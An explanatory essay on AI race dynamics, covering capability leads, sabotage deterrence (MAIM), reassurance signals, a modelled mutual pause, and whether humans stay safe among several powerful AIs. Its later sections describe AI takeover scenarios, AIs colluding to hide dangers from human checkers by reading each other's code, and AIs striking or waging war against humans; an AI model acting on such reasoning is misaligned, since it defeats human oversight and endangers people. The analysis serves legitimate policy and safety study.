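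Finally, a leader may be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in manufacturing or military technology. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive at different times in different fields. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for extra intelligence to produce proportional gains. Even where extra intelligence does help, he thinks many advantages will take years to have practical effects, because people must validate discoveries and manufacture products.

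### One threshold or many steps?

Mazarr concludes that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and that no single moment will let one country dominate the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, find the similarity of competing systems less reassuring. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they compare a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average with one in which it produces 1.02.

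Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the first reaction has about 130 left after 100 generations, while the second has about 7,200. After 500 generations, the first has almost certainly died out and the second has about 20 million. AI research might work similarly if each improvement an AI makes helps it find more. Progress would fade if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and explode if it led to slightly more.

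Yudkowsky and Soares also compare chimpanzee and human brains, which are similar in some ways but have had very different effects on the world. They don't claim that evolution jumped from one to the other, but they think there is probably a similar boundary between current AIs and AIs that can develop their own technologies. They say their broader argument doesn't depend on this boundary. They also note that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-size board without a handicap, and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class at release. These examples are weaker because neither system gave its developer control over competitors, many of which later caught up.

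Scientific progress can be abrupt. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have become as accurate as those of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. AlphaFold reached that accuracy within a few years. They think a lead of several months in AI capability could give a state a massive strategic advantage. Mazarr accepts that his conclusion could change if a single profound threshold appeared, and that leaders might act on a belief in such a threshold even if it didn't exist.

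Gradual progress in skill can also produce a sudden change in what a system can accomplish. Suppose an attack on a network requires 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that completes each step 98% of the time succeeds 67% of the time. A test of single steps would show a moderate improvement, but the network's owner would go from nearly safe to very exposed.

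Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on a simulated company network that AISI built with stronger security controls than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on security challenges of graded difficulty.

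| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| AISI's simulated network | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

On the graded challenges, GPT-6 Astra looks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still fails often. On AISI's network, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. A rival with only Sol could therefore have had a fairly similar AI by some measures and still been unable to match Astra on that network.

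However, the test covered only one kind of target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. A real rival could also use AI to defend itself. The test supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that similar systems can have very different effects, but it provides little evidence about whether this holds in a conflict between states.

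### How far apart are AI systems?

The best public data on lags compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with leading models that companies keep private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that leading models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

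How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that the best ones had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

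The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months when the questions were private but only four to six when they were public. One possible reason is that some developers train their models on material close to the public questions. If so, the public tests make followers look closer than they are.

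None of these figures measures the lead of one top company over another, or of an unreleased model over public ones. The top companies have also changed places. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, found that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead of its competitors. Anthropic sped up similarly in late 2025 and caught up. A leading company therefore can't be sure it will still be ahead by the time it can use its lead.

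The same lag can also mean a larger gap when progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models, before the later stages of training, predicted code they hadn't seen. The error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A six-month lead therefore meant a difference of about 0.011 at the old rate and 0.078 at the new one.

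This may not mean that capability is now growing seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI may have fixed problems that had delayed larger training runs and applied two years of ordinary research at once, in which case the faster pace may not last. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had roughly equal prediction errors but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader capability indexes don't show the sudden change in trend. METR, the research organisation that published Cotra and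 Denain's analysis, suggests that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

### From months to power

The difference in capability that a lead of a given number of months represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. A three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable than its rival if its capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

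Estimating power from that difference requires further assumptions, because benchmarks usually compare one copy of each model, while an agent's power also depends on how many copies it can run and what it controls. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete with the United States even if both had the same models, because China has less computing power. If one state can run a million copies of a model and another can run only 100,000 copies of the same model, the first has ten times as much AI labour. Conversely, a company with the best model may have no army or factories, and its government may be able to shut it down.

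In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, whether a lead is large enough also depends on how long attack and defence take. The leader wins only if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. With a 3-day defence, a lag of 93 days gives it 96 days to attack, and a lag of seven months gives it about 216. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against AISI's network took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so either lead would be ample for breaking into an unguarded company. But permanently disempowering a nuclear-armed state would probably require building large numbers of sensors, interceptors or drones, which could easily take years.

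A lead can also disappear without any research progress by the follower. Delaney points out that a large capability gap may never open if a rival can keep stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A leader that needed 96 days to attack could then lose a 93-day lead as soon as the rival copied the weights.

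## Can states deter or slow a sudden AI breakthrough?

A rival that can't keep up with the leader, or steal from it, could still damage the leader's project before the gap grows. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers each refrain from attacking because the other could still destroy them in return.

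*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a race to build very powerful AI lacks the protection that nuclear retaliation provides. The threat of retaliation deters a first strike by making failure disastrous for the attacker. In the paper's model of an AI race, the follower cannot make such a threat. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control of its AI, both are ruined. The model assumes that winning the race also neutralizes nuclear weapons, which seems doubtful for a lead of a few months. But a follower that accepts this assumption has to act before the leader finishes.

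### The threat of sabotage

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival's AI project itself. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists possible attacks in order of severity. The list starts with cyberattacks on training runs, followed by covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It continues with assassinations of researchers and missile strikes on data centres and power grids, and ends with nuclear weapons, including high-altitude explosions that would wreck electronics across a continent. A state would presumably start with the milder attacks and escalate only if the project continued.

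To sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead, a state first has to detect it. The main example of such an attempt is an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hendrycks as expecting a recursion to take months and be visible enough for rivals to disrupt.

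The threat is believable partly because carrying it out would benefit the saboteur. Colin lost money whenever he punished Rowena, but a state gains by stopping a rival's project if it expects the resulting AI to dominate it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore rejects the complaint that MAIM fails the usual tests of nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, because the saboteur acts first. The victim also doesn't have to know who attacked it, because a state that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start.

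A state also needs the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres for frontier AI contain billions of dollars of hardware and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and effort they would otherwise spend on staying competitive.

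Sabotage is a limited form of preventive attack, so Powell's analysis of shifting power applies to it. The less a conflict destroys, the smaller the shift in power that makes it worthwhile. A cyberattack that destroys little is therefore a more believable threat than a war, but a worried state is also more likely to launch the cyberattack early or by mistake.

### Is losing the project enough of a punishment?

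Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it has little reason not to race and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose a state is considering a project that costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If stopping is worth nothing, the state does better by racing unless sabotage works more than 80% of the time. If each successful attack also does 30 units of other damage, that threshold falls to about 62%. Even without the extra damage, it falls to 40% if the state has a slower programme that nobody would attack and that is worth 40 after costs. Sabotage therefore deters racing much better when the state has an attractive alternative that is safe from attack.

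In line with this reasoning, Hendrycks and Khoja's reply suggests linking threats to especially dangerous methods, such as having AI recursively improve itself, to give rivals a reason to choose safer ones. They add that a state determined to race would be slowed by having to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good defence of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) as a way of slowing a race, but slowing a determined state is less than the assured malfunction that the name implies.

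### Unclear red lines and hidden projects

MIRI's critique says that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define precisely which projects would provoke an attack. Even a recursion has no obvious starting point, because AI systems can take over research gradually. Delaney suggests that the United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs slowly enough that China would never have a clear reason to intervene at any particular moment.

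Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats often work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is more careful because of that uncertainty. Low-level attacks could also show where a state draws the line.

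These comparisons give MAIM only limited support. Both sides can usually tell when a power grid has failed or a jet has crossed a border, but a recursion could run inside a data centre without any change visible from outside. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. David Abecassis of MIRI added that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if recursion proved too late. An earlier line leaves more time but forbids more ordinary research, so states may be less willing to accept it.

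Hidden projects may also become easier to build. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years at the slowest of these rates, or about 28 in two years at the fastest. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, often a single small cluster, so a state that missed the training might have little left to find. Destroying the original data centre wouldn't necessarily help, because the weights of the best open models take up only about one terabyte and it is hard to prove that every copy is gone.

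Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer is that an AI race would have these problems with or without MAIM. They recommend inspections, checks on where chips are, and continuing talks about red lines. They seem right that the danger comes from the race. But their recommendations mean that MAIM needs much of the transparency an arms-control treaty would need, and the rivals would have to establish it while threatening each other's data centres.

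### Escalation and expiry

An attack on a data centre could start the war that MAIM aims to prevent. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim may mistake the attack for a larger one. To limit this danger, supporters of MAIM could build data centres far from cities and military bases. They might also keep cybersecurity somewhat below the highest level so that rivals could monitor progress and would have less need to use missiles, although this would also make theft easier.

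*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions a 2022 suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If such threats worked, they would protect the data centres that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work, so a state could hardly rely on both policies at once.

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also expect norms to change, as norms did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the target may not accept by the time of an attack that sabotage is self-defence, especially if the attacker was wrong about what the project was doing.

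The threat of sabotage may also stop working. Developers could move work underground or train models across many scattered sites. Their AI systems might learn to find and fix security flaws faster than rivals could exploit them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that both sides can verify. Barnett warns that governments may not know when they have passed the point after which restraint is no longer possible. If so, a state might learn that its threat no longer works only after a rival has ignored it.

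### Delaney's three premises

Delaney identifies three premises behind the prediction that MAIM will restrain a leader. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed. The estimate for each premise assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
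| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% | Chinese spies will probably follow American progress closely | Many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence |
| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It has no good reason to trust American promises | It may fear retaliation or expect to catch up anyway |
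| The United States backs down | 60% | American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American leaders may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the estimates puts MAIM's probability at about 25%. Even if Delaney were somewhat too pessimistic and each premise deserved 80%, it would be only 51%. The premises also affect one another. For example, China is less likely to start a fight if it thinks the United States will fight back.

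Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question, and Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly escape control without a long delay might accept some missile strikes to gain that time, while someone who expects nuclear winter to follow might not.

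### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

Sabotage appeals to a follower because the follower can't trust the leader's promises about the future. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince rivals that it would show restraint, meaning that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI made doing so easy. They argue that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to prevent a war, but don't claim that it is the best one.

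Two obstacles may prevent a leading state from reassuring its rivals. One is the commitment problem: a promise that suits the state today may not suit it once it is far stronger. The other is that the state's aims may change, because new people take office or because power changes the current leaders. A rival could therefore correctly judge that today's leaders are peaceful and still have reason to attack.

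Political scientists study how states can show their intentions through *costly signals*, actions whose downsides would deter a state that didn't mean them. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the state faces the downsides.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | Dominance may be worth more than a good reputation |
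| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets left with a third party | The assets may be worth less than dominance |

Sunk costs are a poor way for a leader to show restraint. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then dominate its rivals. An aggressive leader would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so rivals couldn't use the payment to tell them apart.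 But if the leader would lose 110 only by breaking a promise not to dominate its rivals, even an aggressive leader would do better to keep the promise.

It is hard to find something valuable enough that the fear of losing it would make the leading state keep a promise not to attack. Voters may not punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states may be too weak to punish it. Patell and Guest's most concrete idea is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This resembles MAIM, except that the leader agrees to let others damage its AI capacity. The leader might still seize the chips during an attack, and a stock that looks enormous today may be trivial to an economy transformed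 by AI.

The leader could also try to make domination impossible. Developers might train every American AI system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and engineers might design weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. Rivals would need proof that the restrictions worked, that no unrestricted systems existed, and that the restricted ones wouldn't help build unrestricted successors. Nobody can currently provide that proof. A simpler restriction, such as keeping a missile out of a certain country's airspace, may be easier to check than one that depends on detecting who attacked first.

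Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack, however. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 by starting a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that decisive dominance is possible, a 60% chance that, if so, the United States would achieve it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. The overall chance of domination is 24%, so the rival attacks. If American policy lowered the chance of use to 60%, the overall chance would fall to 18%, and the rival would wait.

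Fairly weak measures, such as regular talks or stronger congressional control over the use of force, could therefore prevent a war when a rival is already unsure whether the United States is about to become dominant and wants to use its power. They would do little if the rival were certain of both. They could even backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead the rival to think that such weapons were on the way.

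### Stopping together

A leader and its rival could instead agree that neither will race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument that such an agreement will fail because the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument because racing increases the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, through accidents, misuse or a preventive war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a related view, held by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. If the dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, restraint is the better choice only for a country that is more than 80% sure the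 other will also show restraint. Even rivals that don't want to race may therefore need a way to check on each other.

### Gan's model of a mutual pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower, that would each prefer to race while the other waits. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could restart secretly, and the other would then have a limited time to find out and respond.

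The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. It makes progress partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If research speed is constant, catching up takes

ln(1 + *u*) / δ months

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is how much faster diffusion is than the follower's own research at the start. With δ at about 13% and *u* at 3.9, this comes to 12 months. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

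During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret project begun after 24 months would therefore have 16 times the computing power of one begun on the first day and could do research four times as fast. Since the gap to close is no larger, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, although an inspector comparing the two countries' AI systems would see no change.

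Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and restarts. If *P* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay when

2.5 ≥ 1.0*P* + 3.2(1 − *P*)

so *P* must be at least about 32%. Discoveries happen at random at an average rate of *m* per month. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

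Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference in value between pausing and racing, so *m* can't exceed about 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the *critical window* of 6.89 months. If a country has less time than this to respond, deterring the other would cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost per country | Most that each will pay | Can the pause continue? |
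|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9. Powell's declining state could see its rival growing stronger, but here the danger grows without any change in either country's AI systems.

### What moves the limit

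| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
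| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan supposes that it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and will pay more for monitoring.

The last row of the table may be the most worrying for a pause between well-matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research instead of diffusion. If the two countries were also equal in capability, either could take the lead as soon as it cheated, so an agreement would be possible only if a short lead weren't decisive. Gan finds that the pause could hold until month 12.4 if a cheating country needed the equivalent of the first 12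 months of a full-speed race to win, but that it couldn't hold at all if the country needed only the first six.

In the model, a limit on new chips would slow the fall in catch-up time, and a complete freeze would stop it. In practice, a freeze would also have to cover algorithm research, because more efficient algorithms help a secret project in much the same way as extra chips.

The figure of 18.9 months depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Gan chose the four payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control behind the payoffs. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the rate of growth in computing power and gives the leader a fixed 12-month window for secret advances. If that window shrank too, the limit could fall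 to month 12.4.

Some of the model's assumptions affect more than the date. It treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, but in Gan's example, a leader that waited through a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would still reach the final level of capability first. At the minimum level of monitoring, about 68% of secret advances would succeed. A selfish country wouldn't attempt one, but a country that misjudged its chances might.

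The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In the example it is, because restarting is worth 1.0 to a country that discovers cheating and waiting is worth only 0.6. But the danger that makes a pause attractive can also make it harder to enforce. Gan also tried a scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement could then last only until month 10.4.

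*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a further deterrent, a public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. This is hard to enforce against a winner that dominates everyone else. Manheim answers that a future superintelligence would know about the agreement and could undo the advantage of whoever had cheated to build it. This works only if that AI cares more about the agreement than about its developer's wishes, much as A had to care how B treated C, and a developer planning to cheat would have a strong incentive to train the AI not to.

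### Talks and voluntary limits in autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but haven't announced anything as specific as Gan's pause. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)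 found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. The incident channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for sabotage, but it wouldn't help either side find a secret project.

Companies have proposed limits of their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in a September essay for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development (described in Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

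In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors had no obligation to wait.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a broader arrangement on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

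Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but warned that companies could easily game the measure. A limit on prediction would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. A company could then stay within the limit and still achieve the sudden jump in capability that the limit was meant to prevent.

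## Would humans be safe among AIs of graded strength?

If limits on AI development fail or expire, humans may live among AIs stronger than they are. Humans would then be in E's position, at the bottom of the ranking. Some writers find this prospect fairly reassuring, provided the AIs are close enough in strength to restrain one another.

### The case for many AIs

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) has argued that one AI is unlikely to take over the world while others have comparable power. Power is usually spread very unevenly among people, companies and countries, but a single one rarely holds as much as 80% of it. AIs will probably come from competing projects, and developers will adjust them for different purposes. An AI that tried to seize everything would therefore have to defeat other AIs as well as humanity.

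Even an AI that could win a war against humans might not gain by starting one. War wastes resources and may fail, while an AI that works, trades and obeys the law can get very rich. Barnett expects AIs to live under laws that descend from today's and still cover humans, who could keep their rights and much of their property after losing most of their influence. AIs that own property would have some reason to support this, since an AI that lets another rob humans may be robbed next. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at about 10%.

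Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think humans would be safer in a multipolar world. Suppose each powerful AI has a 10% chance of being *aligned*, meaning it shares humanity's values. If one AI comes to dominate, there is a 90% chance it isn't aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Even AIs that aren't aligned might want human support, as large states sometimes want small ones in their coalitions.

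This argument works best if the AIs acquire their values independently. If each of 20 independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if all 20 learned their values through the same unreliable method, they might all be aligned or all misaligned, in which case the chance would still be 10%. The aligned AIs would also need enough power to protect people from the others. An AI with a tenth of the total power, guarding people who have almost none, might be unable to do so.

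Humans could also die as bystanders in a war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this risk could make a single AI safer for humans than many. Suppose humans had a 50% chance of doing well among many AIs at peace, no chance among AIs at war, and a 10% chance under a single AI. Humans would still be better off with many AIs as long as the probability of a lasting war was below 80%.

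### Deals that leave humans out

Yudkowsky predicts in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He expects them to make deals by reasoning about one another's code, which humans can't do reliably.

In Yudkowsky's example, humans ask one AI to check another's design for a very small machine. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. He argues that the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved its design.

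Suppose one AI designs a machine and another checks it for hidden dangers. Humans would pay the checker 1 for reporting a danger, but the two AIs could split 100 if the checker kept quiet. If the designer can only promise to share, the checker should report the danger, because the designer would have no reason to share once its machine was running. But if the checker can read the designer's code and see that it will split the 100 evenly, keeping quiet is worth 50 to the checker. Humans could offer more than 50, but the checker would have to trust them to pay.

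European history offers a discouraging comparison, because the Europeans' treaties and balance of power usually did not protect weaker peoples in Africa or China. European states had fought one another for centuries, yet in 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer Rebellion. There were exceptions, such as Siam, which stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border, although it lost territory to both.

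The comparison is less apt when AIs first become powerful, because humans will have built them and will start out owning the computers and running the courts. Africans had no such control over the states that met in Berlin. The comparison becomes more apt if AIs gradually take over those assets and institutions.

### What could make AI promises binding?

Two AIs could let each other read the programs that will make their later decisions. For this to work, each has to know that the program it reads is the one the other will run. It also has to understand the program, which may be hard even for an AI, since today's developers can't fully explain how their own models reach decisions.

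Two AIs could also merge their goals by building a successor that serves both, with each AI's share reflecting its bargaining power. Suppose one AI would win a war against the other 60% of the time, and the war would destroy 20% of everything at stake. Fighting would give them an expected 48% and 32% of the original stakes, so both would do better with a successor that devoted 60% of its resources to the first AI's goals and 40% to the second's. Humans would get a share only if they could affect the outcome of such a war, or if one of the AIs cared about them.

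Barnett replies that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. Engineers can already combine the parameters of two models, but he doubts that this reliably produces an agent that pursues a mixture of two sets of values. If AIs gradually get better at coordinating, he expects people to notice power becoming concentrated and respond before the harm is extreme. He thinks humans will probably hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do, and that smarter successors can deal with anything beyond that.

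This argument is a good reply to the idea that AIs will suddenly act as one, but a less convincing reason to expect safety. People have noticed the harm from climate change and ransomware for years without stopping either. AIs also don't need perfect coordination to exclude humans. Trusting each other more than they trust people may be enough. The European powers divided up most of Africa even though they coordinated so badly that they later fought two world wars.

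Developers could make collusion harder by having several different AIs criticize each design, giving them separate information and erasing their memory between tasks. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI that produced the design would have to persuade every critic to collude, including some it knew nothing about. These precautions aren't especially expensive, but a developer in a hurry may skip them, as many do with computer security.

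### Would AIs and humans fight?

In his paper on war between AIs and humanity, Goldstein argues that AIs wouldn't need a government to go to war. They might start with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money, form police forces for mutual protection and eventually raise taxes. Poorly coordinated AIs could still fight a guerrilla war inside a human state.

Goldstein expects peace deals between AIs and humans to be unusually hard to reach, partly because the two sides would disagree about who would win. Suppose again that war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. If humans think they have a 90% chance of winning, they expect fighting to get them 72% of the original stakes. If the AIs think they have a 40% chance, they expect 32%. These add up to 104%, so no division of the stakes can give both sides what they expect from war. With losses of 20%, peace becomes impossible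 once humans' estimate of their own chance of winning exceeds the AIs' estimate of that chance by more than 25 percentage points.

States can usually judge a rival's strength roughly from its past wars and the size of its army. But AIs and humans have never fought a war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning one. The weapons would also be unfamiliar, and some existing weapons, such as nerve gas, don't affect software. Goldstein also worries that many people will keep thinking of AIs as obedient tools, and so put their own chance of winning close to 100%.

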